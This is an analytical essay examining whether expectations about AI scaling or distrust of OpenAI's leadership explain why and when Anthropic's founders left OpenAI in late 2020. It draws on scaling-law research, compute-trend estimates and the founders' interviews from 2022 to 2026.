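# Did urgency about scaling drive the timing of Anthropic's founding in 2021?

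## What happened between GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic?

Anthropic is an American AI company, best known for its Claude language models. Former employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021, a few weeks after they resigned. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and *Anthropic*, Singh's profile for the Indian magazine Open, put its value at $1.5 trillion. The founders left one company that was building very large AI models, a technology they thought could be dangerous, and started another. People have argued ever since about their reasons and their timing. In some accounts, they hurried because they expected AI to become powerful within a few years. Others describe a falling-out with OpenAI's leaders that would have led to resignations regardless of how the technology was progressing.

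### OpenAI in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Musk, then its main funder, left in early 2018 and Altman took charge, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey that the Greek newspaper To Vima also ran. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

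OpenAI needed sums like that for compute, the amount of calculation it takes to train or run a model. Its researchers were betting on scaling, which means making models more capable by using more compute, data and parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). GPT-3, a language model released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier. It had learned from a huge body of internet text to predict the next word, and could write emails, stories and much else on request. In the summer of 2020 it was clearly a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time.

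AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue what people intend. The term already covered a wide range of worries. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) used bias as its example when explaining the new company to business readers. GPT-3 had absorbed prejudices from its training text, and the model was so large that they were hard to find, let alone trace to their source. Dario Amodei, who led the group that left OpenAI, worried about such flaws and also about the chance that advanced AI could devastate civilisation.

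### The people who left

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and came to OpenAI from Google in 2016. By 2020 he was vice president of research, and OpenAI (2020) credited him and Sutskever with jointly setting the lab's research direction. His sister Daniela had got to know Brockman while working at the payments company Stripe, and he later recruited her to OpenAI. She managed engineers, handled hiring, and for a time co-led the language-model project. By the time she left, she was vice president of safety and policy. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran a philanthropy that took the dangers of AI seriously, and he sat on OpenAI's board.

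The usual list of founders has five more names. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor, led the research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Sam McCandlish worked with him on that research. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Chris Olah studied interpretability, which tries to explain what the parts inside a neural network do. Jack Clark, a former journalist, ran policy. Some lists also include Ben Mann, an engineer on GPT-3, for a total of eight founders.

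When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding, it listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and methods for training models on human preferences. Few people had better evidence than this team about what a larger model could do, so the team's expectations deserve more weight, though its members' careers also depended on the idea that scaling mattered.

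The main dates are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| November 2019 | Altman tells the board that Dario Amodei, newly promoted to vice president of research, will report directly to him (To Vima) |
| January 2020 | Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues publish their scaling laws for language models |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 and soon afterwards sells access to its models, its first commercial product (OpenAI) |
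| Late 2020 | A group forms around Amodei to start a company |
| December 2020 | The group resigns at a staff meeting; OpenAI tells the public on 29 December |
| 26 January 2021 | Anthropic incorporates |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces $124 million in funding, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Anthropic) |

### The staff meeting

There are two accounts of the December meeting. In the public one, which OpenAI posted at the end of the month, Amodei thanked Altman and told his colleagues, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity." Altman wished the founders well and said he looked forward to working with them. OpenAI said their new project would probably do less product development and more research.

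The other version comes from Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book and published an account of the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, retells it for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Altman opened the video meeting with the usual research news and then handed over to Amodei, who said calmly that he and six other senior people were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Shocked emoji filled the chat. Staff wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager was. Clark typed "I love you all", and then OpenAI removed the seven from the call, shut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. A few hours later the seven met on another video call and drank a toast. They had no computers, no chips, no data and no settled name, though Sparrow Systems was an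 early candidate.

The two versions agree on the event but differ on the mood. One reason may be that the two sides had already agreed not to disparage each other in public, according to 龙's summary of Roose's account. The courtesies of December 2020 are therefore poor evidence that the parting was friendly. The lockout is not much better evidence of bitterness, since companies often cut off people who are leaving to compete with them. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese summary of the same article, describes a secret Slack group in which the seven had discussed, before the lockout, which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many GPUs (the chips that train large models) they would need.

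### Seven, eleven or fourteen

Reports disagree about how many people left, mostly because they count different groups. Seven people resigned at the meeting. Anthropic also had seven founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public and which refers to the two Amodeis and "our five other co-founders".

The larger figures include employees who followed. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts the two siblings and at least nine others. Hagey's Wall Street Journal report says the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees", or about thirteen people in all. In June 2021, Tech Brew counted around twelve other OpenAI alumni, which makes about fourteen with the siblings. These figures are compatible because the exit terms reportedly gave the group a few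 weeks to recruit from OpenAI, so the total should have grown after December.

### Three decisions

Anthropic's founders decided to leave OpenAI, to start a company that would build frontier models, and to do both in late 2020. These were separate choices, although short accounts of the founding tend to treat them as a single act.

Amodei himself nearly left OpenAI before GPT-3. Hagey reports that he considered quitting after Brockman proposed, in the autumn of 2017, that OpenAI sell AGI to governments. According to 龙, he thought about moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019, but Kaplan suggested that they take everyone who cared about safety and set up on their own. The plan to found a company therefore came to Amodei later than the wish to leave.

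A safety researcher who wanted to leave OpenAI had options besides founding a frontier company. Paul Christiano, who worked on making AI systems do what people intend, left the same winter and set up a small nonprofit for theoretical research.

It is less clear how committed the founders were to building a commercial company. In its launch announcement Anthropic promised "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems", and Amodei said he expected to focus on research at first. According to 龙, he pictured a laboratory of about fifty people. The plan was to build large models and deploy them later. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives a stronger commercial rationale, reporting that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. But that article explains a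 governance body that Anthropic set up later, and the belief may have grown stronger after 2021.

Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Such a company can raise money from investors, which a charity cannot, and its directors may turn down profit for the sake of the mission. The stated purpose could fit a small research group or a very large business, so it is weak evidence of which one the founders had in mind.

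### Two explanations

The urgency explanation is that the founders left when they did because they expected scaling to produce dangerous capabilities soon. It starts from a claim Amodei made to colleagues in 2017, in a 26-page internal essay called "Big Blob of Compute", that machine intelligence is mostly a function of scale. If so, progress depends more on money and chips than on new ideas, and both can arrive quickly. Anyone who wants to do safety work on the most capable models, or to influence how other laboratories behave, has to be in place before those models exist, and it takes time to hire a team and buy compute. On this view, GPT-3 showed that there was little time to prepare, and another two years at OpenAI would have delayed this preparation.

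The governance explanation is that the founders no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, decision-making or culture. The press reported this explanation from its first coverage of the company. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, a Financial Times report (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Hagey's report adds struggles over power and credit, some of which began years earlier. On this view, the founders left when they lost that trust, and they would have stayed to build GPT-4 at OpenAI under leaders they believed in, however close AGI looked.

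Neither explanation easily accounts for all three decisions. Faith in scaling did not separate the people who left from those who stayed, since Sutskever stayed, and so did Alec Radford, whose research had started the GPT series. Distrust is a good reason to resign, but it does little to explain raising $124 million for computationally intensive research. Governance may explain why they left, and urgency may explain the kind of company they founded, while either could explain the timing.

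The two pressures are also hard to separate because each strengthens the other. Doubts about a chief executive's honesty matter much more to someone who expects the company to build AGI within a few years. The timing does little to separate them either. OpenAI's executives were fighting over their reviews of one another in March 2020, and GPT-3 came out in May. Both pressures were rising in the same few months, so a departure in December fits either.

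## What did scaling research lead the founders to expect, and how soon?

The urgency explanation holds only if the founders believed, before they left OpenAI, that much larger models were coming soon and that size would make them much more capable. They had published data on the effect of size. How soon they expected larger models is harder to establish, because the most detailed public statement dates from 2018 and much of the other evidence comes from interviews Amodei gave years later.

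### Where the belief came from

Amodei believed in scaling before the GPT models existed. He told Patel in an August 2023 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he came to this view gradually between 2014 and 2017. In his first AI job, at the Chinese company Baidu, his group had to build the best speech recogniser it could. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and saw very consistent patterns in the results. At first he assumed that this was a quirk of speech. Then he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn", and over the next few years he saw the same thing in systems that played video games and controlled robots.

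Amodei's 2017 essay "Big Blob of Compute" generalised from this experience. He described its contents in February 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential*. He recalled listing seven things that matter:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that stays useful at any scale, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
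- two technical conditions that keep the numbers inside the network stable

The essay was not specifically about language models, which were then one line of research among several.

He said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the essay, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so his memory of the date is slightly off. The year is probably right, because Roose's reporting also puts the essay in 2017, and Roose had internal emails and chat logs, according to 量子位. Neither account of the essay mentions a date by which machines would become intelligent. The essay was a theory of what causes progress, and someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI to take forty years.

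GPT-1 turned Amodei's attention to language. Radford had trained it to predict text, and with a little further training it could also do other tasks. Amodei told Patel that a good language model therefore seemed "halfway to everywhere", and that it was obvious how to make one bigger.

### The 2018 trend

In May 2018, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published the nearest thing to a timetable, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. (The original post gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded a day later.) If compute had doubled every two years, in line with the usual pace of improvement in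 computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold.

They aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the total change is 300,000-fold. Where they could, they counted the arithmetic operations in a training run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed the chips ran at about a third of their top speed.

In OpenAI's full article, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (named after its main chart), Amodei and Hernandez wrote that the trend could last "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to feel sure it would end in the short term. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

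Spending limits left little room for compute to keep growing tenfold a year. If the largest run used $5 million of hardware in 2018 and the cost rose in step with compute, it would reach $500 billion in 2023, half of the world's hardware budget. Cheaper chips would delay this, but not by many years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an early outside analysis, called the growth "astoundingly fast". Anyone who took the trend seriously in 2018 should have expected either an enormous increase in compute by the early 2020s or a marked slowdown.

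Amodei and Hernandez concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress meant that work to address safety and malicious use had to start immediately. This is good evidence of urgency, because a future founder put his name to it two and a half years before he resigned. But the article ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI, so in 2018 the urgency was a reason to join the company.

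### The scaling-law formula

The scaling laws that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) were much more precise than the 2018 trend. Amodei and Brown were among the other authors, and Clark and Olah commented on drafts, so six of Anthropic's seven founders had some part in the paper. Radford was also an author, and Sutskever gave feedback.

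The team trained a large number of models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. They then tested each model on text it had not seen and recorded its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network's shape, such as its depth or width, made very little difference. Scale made a large and regular one. When a training run makes the best use of its compute, the loss L follows this formula:

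L = (310,000,000 / C)^0.050

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second.

The predicted loss is about 2.66 for a run of 1 petaflop/s-day and about 2.37 for a run of 10. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss by a further 11%, to 2.11. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

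Kaplan and colleagues described these as diminishing returns, but people were impressed by the regularity of the relation, which held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of a slowdown at the top end. A laboratory with the budget for a run a hundred times larger than its last could predict the loss before spending the money.

Kaplan and colleagues cautioned in the paper that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss led to better results on useful tasks, and that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in ability. Researchers therefore could not use the formula to predict the loss at which a model would become dangerous.

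The other caution is that the formula cannot hold indefinitely. People's next words are partly unpredictable, so the error in predicting language cannot fall to zero and the curve must eventually flatten. Kaplan and colleagues found that their equations for compute and for data contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, though they thought the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

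Kaplan and colleagues advised that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent review, links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind researchers revised the formulas, finding that model and data should grow at about the same rate. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, well under half of GPT-3's number, but it learned from more than four times as much text and performed better. The founders were right that scaling worked but partly wrong about the best way to do it. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the scaling laws were "starting to bend", although practical performance kept rising.

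### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 came out four months after the scaling-law paper and tested these ideas with more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the scaling experiments. Brown and his co-authors reported that its loss stayed close to the predicted curve.

When a user wrote a few examples of a task in the prompt, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern correctly with no further training, an ability that the loss formula could not have predicted. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and larger models were better at it. GPT-1 had needed extra training for each new task.

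Some abilities appeared suddenly. Amodei told Patel that he and his colleagues could predict a model's loss to several significant figures, but not when it would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the difference between forecasting the average weather and forecasting the weather on a particular day. He added that the underlying change may be gradual even when an ability seems to appear abruptly, because a model's chance of getting a sum right may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand before anyone sees it succeed. People who worried about dangerous abilities therefore had a reason to prepare early, since they could not tell from the loss curve when those abilities would appear.

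GPT-3 also covered most of the range in which the founders could trust their formula. Training it took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, based on the paper's rule of six operations per parameter per token and GPT-3's roughly 300 billion training tokens. That is about a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to fail. When the group resigned in December, its best evidence supported extending the curve to one more model, perhaps several, but the founders were extrapolating beyond that.

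Amodei himself was unsure in 2020 whether scaling was the best way forward. He told Patel that GPT-3 had seemed to him to grasp "the essence of language", and that he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would now be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model. This possibility could have made AGI seem closer, since less scale would be needed. In 2023 he cited his thinking at the time as an example of something he had not foreseen well, because models had further to go in language than he had thought.

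### From compute to a calendar

The scaling-law formula relates error to compute and does not include time. A tenfold increase in compute lowers error by the same 11% whether it takes six months or sixty years. Predicting when an improvement will arrive therefore also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow.

A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so a doubling time of 3.4 months gives a tenfold increase in about 11 months. Later analyses estimated slower growth. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems, compared with 15 in the OpenAI analysis. They found that among recent systems, compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models and every 9.9 months for a small group of very large ones. They also cited a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled after 2018,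 with a doubling time of more than two years.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time for 10 times the compute (error falls 11%) | Time for 1,000 times the compute (error falls 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11 months | 2.8 years |
| Ordinary models, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 19 months | 4.7 years |
| Very large models, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 33 months | 8.2 years |
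| Lyzhov's estimate, 2018 to 2020 | over 2 years | over 6 years | about 20 years or more |

Counting from December 2020, a thousandfold increase arrives in late 2023 at the rate in the first row and in early 2029 at the rate in the third. The same scaling law can therefore justify great haste or a much calmer pace. None of these rates is very certain. Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 very large models, estimated their doubling time at 7.7 to 17.1 months, and were not confident that such models formed a separate group.

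The founders could not have read these later studies before they left, but they could already see that the record for compute was rising much more slowly than the trend Amodei and Hernandez had published. By Lyzhov's estimate, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was two and a half years older. At the published rate, the record should have risen more than 500-fold in that time.

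Future growth may still have looked fast from inside OpenAI. Much of the compute in the earlier record-setting systems went into playing games, and language models had started from a far lower base. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the number of parameters rose more than a hundredfold in little over a year. People who worked on language models had just watched the fastest growth in the field and might naturally have expected more of it. But part of that jump came from catching up with the compute DeepMind had already used on Go, and that source of growth would end once language models had caught up.

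### The founders' own forecasts

Apart from the 2018 article, the public record contains few forecasts with dates that the founders made before 2021. Before OpenAI began to train GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach the level of AGI, and this held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in the American technology publication The Information. Microsoft invested in July 2019, so the team must have had this worry by the first half of that year.

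If the report is accurate, at least some of the group thought that AGI might be one training run away, though people can act on such a fear while thinking it quite unlikely. The profile also describes Amodei pushing for OpenAI to review research for "information hazards" before sharing it, and making many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private, which suggests he took near-term danger seriously. But the group published its scaling laws in January 2020, where competitors could read them, and that is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AGI was about to arrive.

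Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing". He was answering a question about whether AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, which he now considered 90% likely. If he also had a ten-year window in mind in 2019, he saw an even chance of this happening by about 2029, but he did not specify the window. People who turn out to have been right tend to remember being surer than they were, but the odds he remembered are modest, which makes them a little more believable.

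In the founding vision he wrote in 2021, Amodei predicted that AGI would cost only about $10 billion to build, according to 龙's summary of Roose's article. The summary doesn't specify whether this meant a single training run or the whole effort, including staff and failed attempts. It also doesn't mention a year for when AGI would be built.

Still, the ten-billion-dollar estimate gave anyone who believed it a reason for urgency. The sum was ten times Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and about eighty times what Anthropic raised in its first round. It was far beyond a start-up's means, but a large technology company could have found the money in a year or two if its executives had wanted to. Someone who believed the estimate would have thought that the main obstacle to AGI was a decision to spend, which executives could make quickly and without anyone outside the company seeing it coming.

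Amodei's estimate of what AGI would cost looks low by his own later standards. In September 2023 he told the investment firm a16z that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and that in 2025 a single model might cost several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B". One model, in other words, could cost as much as he had once expected AGI to cost. Such an underestimate would have made AGI seem closer in 2021 than it was.

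Together, these beliefs gave the founders reason to think that AGI could come within a decade and possibly much sooner. How far a year's delay would set them back depended on how fast compute was growing. If it doubled every 3.4 months, the leading models would use nearly twelve times as much compute after a year, but if it doubled every 9.9 months, they would use a little over twice as much. Amodei had co-published the faster rate in 2018, but GPT-3 used far less compute than that rate predicted. It is unclear which rate he and the other founders had in mind when they decided to leave.

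## How have the founders explained their decision to leave?

The founders have explained several times why they left OpenAI, talking about scaling, safety and a shared vision, and in recent years about trust. None of them says in the statements described here that the group left in late 2020 because time was short. Most of the statements come from Dario Amodei and a few from his sister Daniela, so they are better evidence of the Amodeis' reasons than of the other five founders'.

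### The first announcements

When OpenAI announced the departure in December 2020, it gave no reason and wrote that Amodei had "always shared our goal of responsible AI". The only hint of a difference was the remark about less product development, which OpenAI attributed to the founders.

In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger. Mira Murati, a senior executive, took on the job of bringing research, products and safety work closer together. This emphasis on safety may have been a response to complaints from the people who were leaving. But OpenAI was losing both its vice president of research and its vice president of safety and policy, so it would have wanted to reassure people about safety whatever the reason for the departures.

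Anthropic did not mention OpenAI when it announced its funding in May 2021. It said it planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools for understanding them, and build human feedback into their development and use. The plan included both scaling and safety, but Anthropic did not present either as a reason the founders had left. For its account of the split, the Financial Times relied on "two people familiar with the split", in a passage Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, a page of reading notes.

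The purpose clause in the company's 2021 certificate of incorporation is no more informative about motives. Willison points out that every later version up to 2024 uses the phrase "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Neither wording includes a date or a warning, so founders who expected AGI in three years could have used the same words as founders who expected it in thirty.

### Scaling plus safety

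The Amodeis gave a much fuller explanation in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When the host, Lucas Perry, asked what they had intended in forming Anthropic, Daniela said that the seven of them wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed closely about AI research and safety. Most of the early employees had already worked together at OpenAI, at Google or in universities.

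Her brother described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He said the group had been making it inside a larger organisation and eventually concluded that it would be better to have one devoted entirely to the bet, which could make every strategic decision with it in mind. Neither of them criticised OpenAI, and their explanation would fit a research team that had simply outgrown its employer.

In this interview, Dario said he thought that models with at least some of the worrying properties of future systems had existed only for the last couple of years, and perhaps not five years earlier. These models were open-ended, hard to predict and in narrow ways more capable than people. He gave the example of arithmetic, where a model with five billion parameters always failed to add three-digit numbers and one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80% of the sums right. This is a reason to have started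 around 2020, because the research had become possible, but the urgency explanation requires the founders to have thought that they would soon lose the chance to do it.

He also sounded unhurried. He said the argument that AI might threaten humanity could be legitimate "in the long term", but doubted that talking about it a lot was very useful at that point. He said Anthropic should build large models but should not race ahead of other laboratories or build much bigger models than theirs.

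In July 2023, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked Amodei why he had left OpenAI, and Fortune published his answer that September in *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling alone was not enough, because more compute does not give a model good values. The people who held both beliefs "really trusted each other and wanted to work together", so they started their own company.

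This explanation is close to the 2022 account but adds trust among the people who left. Amodei did not say whether they trusted the people who stayed. He also told Kahn that models might help people do very bad things within a couple of years, while the risks to human survival were "not going to happen tomorrow". Both were predictions made in 2023.

### Doubts about OpenAI's leaders

By early 2025 Amodei was willing to say that OpenAI's leaders had been part of the problem. He gave his most complete account of how his different reasons fitted together in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, when Michael Froman, the council's president, asked him why he had left.

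Amodei began his explanation with scaling. He said that in 2019 and 2020, he and his future co-founders were measuring how models improved in training runs that cost $1,000 or $10,000. They forecast that the trend would continue up to runs costing $10 billion. If it did, the models would have huge effects on the economy and serious ones on national security. He added that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted this, although many people inside and outside the company did not.

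He then said that a technology this important had to be built the right way. The models were unpredictable and hard to control, and people and governments could misuse them. OpenAI had promised at its founding to be careful about these things. The group did not feel that OpenAI's leaders were "taking these things seriously", for reasons he declined to go into, so it left.

On this account, the founders and OpenAI's leaders agreed that bigger models would be better, and both expected much more powerful ones. The founders left because, in Amodei's view, only their side was acting accordingly.

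Amodei went further in July 2025, when he spoke to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz about leaving OpenAI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that, without mentioning Altman directly, he said safety work can succeed only if a company's leaders are trustworthy and have sincere motives. He added that someone who works for a dishonest leader is "just contributing to something bad".

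This makes honesty a condition for doing safety work at all. Safety researchers make a company look more responsible, and they may also make its models easier to sell. Those effects are good if the leaders intend to use the work well, but otherwise the researchers are helping to build something they would rather not see built. Someone who thought this way could leave a company even if its official safety policies were good.

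In February 2026 Dario Amodei returned to a milder version of his explanation in an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath for People by WTF's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* summarised his answer. He again gave two reasons, scaling and responsible development. He said the group had made the case for scaling to OpenAI's leaders, who were "kind of starting to believe us" and eventually went in that direction. However, he was not convinced that the company was seriously committed to building AI in the right way, despite its talk about doing so. He advised leaving to pursue your own vision rather than arguing with someone else's, because then you answer only for your own mistakes.

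### The June 2026 interview

Amodei made his harshest public statement in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, released on 17 June 2026. Emily Chang asked him what had really happened at OpenAI and what he had disagreed about.

He started by saying that anyone building powerful technology faces difficult decisions, and that Anthropic often does not know whether it is making the right ones. He said that there were many valid disagreements about safety and that the group had had some of them with OpenAI, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He added that people at Anthropic also disagreed with him and with one another.

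He also gave distrust as a separate reason for leaving. He felt that people were not honest, that their values were not what they said they were, and that they were "not in it for the reasons that they say". He mentioned "disturbing patterns of behavior" but described no incident. He concluded that there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

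Amodei said that there had been disagreements about safety, but that they would not have been enough to make him leave without the distrust. Posts that spread widely afterwards correctly reported that he ranked distrust first, but wrongly claimed that he had denied safety was a reason he left.

Editing does not explain the mistake, because both of the shorter versions Bloomberg released include the line about safety disagreements. One is a programme, which Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026) reproduces, and the other is a three-minute clip, Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). The programme leaves out the "disturbing patterns of behavior" and the remark about people's real reasons, which makes Amodei sound gentler than he had been. Business Today reported that Amodei explained in the same interview how concerns about safety and governance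 had led him to leave, which is nearly the opposite of what the viral posts said.

The distrust was partly about safety. OpenAI's leaders had always said that they wanted AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, so saying that their stated reasons were not their real ones meant saying, at least in part, that they did not mean this. Amodei seems to have distinguished disagreements among people who all want AI to go well, which he could live with, from doubts about whether the people in charge wanted that at all.

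Daniela Amodei gave a quite different account in a podcast that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published twelve days later. She said the founders had been running towards something rather than away from something, which is much closer to what both siblings said in 2022. The founders' account has therefore changed mostly because Dario is now telling it differently.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

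The table compares the reasons he gives for leaving in each interview. It leaves out shortage of time because he does not give that as a reason in any of them.

| Interview | Scaling | Safety | Trust | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 (Future of Life Institute) | Half of the bet | The other half | Not mentioned | Shared among the founders |
| July 2023 (Fortune) | First shared belief | Second shared belief | The founders trusted each other | Shared among the founders |
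| Early 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations) | Raised the stakes; leaders agreed | Leaders did not take it seriously | Implied | Not mentioned |
| July 2025 (Lichtenberg) | Not mentioned | Depends on honest leaders | Main reason | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 (NDTV) | First reason; leaders were coming round | Doubted OpenAI's commitment | Implied | The founders had their own |
| June 2026 (Bloomberg Originals) | Not mentioned | Disagreements, but not enough alone | Main reason | Not shared with OpenAI |

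Amodei's 2023 and 2026 answers differ, but both can be true, since colleagues who lose faith in their boss often trust one another more. In 2023 he was describing the people who left, who trusted one another and held the same two beliefs. In 2026 he was describing the people they had left, whom he did not trust and whose vision he did not share.

The 2026 answer no longer included scaling. This may be because OpenAI's leaders were not opposed to it. In the interviews in between, Amodei said they already accepted scaling or were coming to accept it. His belief in scaling helps explain why these particular people wanted to work together, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they could not keep working for Altman.

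The 2026 answer is also the strongest support any founder has given for the governance explanation. If disagreements over safety were not enough to make Amodei leave, he might have stayed and argued under leaders he trusted. The date of the departure would then depend on when he stopped trusting the leadership, and he did not say when that was.

### How far to trust these accounts

The early statements may have been incomplete because of the mutual non-disparagement agreement that Roose reported, which can forbid even true criticism. In 2024 OpenAI released many former employees from such promises, but not those whose agreements bound both sides. That year an Anthropic co-founder wrote that the company would continue to honour its own non-disparagement obligations, including those from mutual agreements, but did not name the other parties.

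The terms of the 2020 agreement are not public, so it is unclear what it covered or whether it has ended. Amodei's remarks in June 2026 would be surprising if a broad promise was still in force. The agreement may have expired, or he may have thought he was safe as long as he named no one and described no incident.

If the agreement did exist, we can infer as little from the founders' silence about distrust in 2022 and 2023 as from the courtesies of December 2020. We can infer more from their silence about urgency, because Amodei could have told Perry or Kahn that the group expected AGI soon and had to hurry, and no one at OpenAI could have called that an insult.

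The founders may have had other reasons to keep quiet about urgency. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic should not be trying to "ramp up excitement or hype" about giant models. A founder who feared a race might well have avoided saying publicly that powerful AI was near. But Amodei spoke more openly in later years, and even then he did not give this as his reason for leaving.

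The later statements have the opposite problem, because they come from a competitor. Hagey's Wall Street Journal report, in To Vima, describes an internal strategy of presenting Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and says that Amodei has likened OpenAI and others to tobacco companies. Hagey wrote that the founders left over safety concerns but also because of "personal wounds". Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that business customers care a lot about trust. A company selling to those customers benefits from an account in which OpenAI's leaders are dishonest and Anthropic's are not, and Anthropic was four months away from filing to sell its shares.

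Amodei could have lost trust in Altman in 2020 and also found it convenient to say so in 2026, so having a motive doesn't make his claim false. Altman has been more generous. According to the narrator of the Moconomy version, he has said that for all his differences with Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company". That is also convenient for him, since it makes the quarrel look one-sided.

Anthropic wrote its October 2026 prospectus for another audience, investors. The opening pages restate the company's public purpose and explain who will control it, but do not discuss the break with OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and he thought it played down the dangers of AI considerably. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they are usually careful in a prospectus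 about facts such as the number of founders. A prospectus is a poor source for emotions such as fear or anger, and the calm tone of this one is weak evidence of how the founders felt in 2020.

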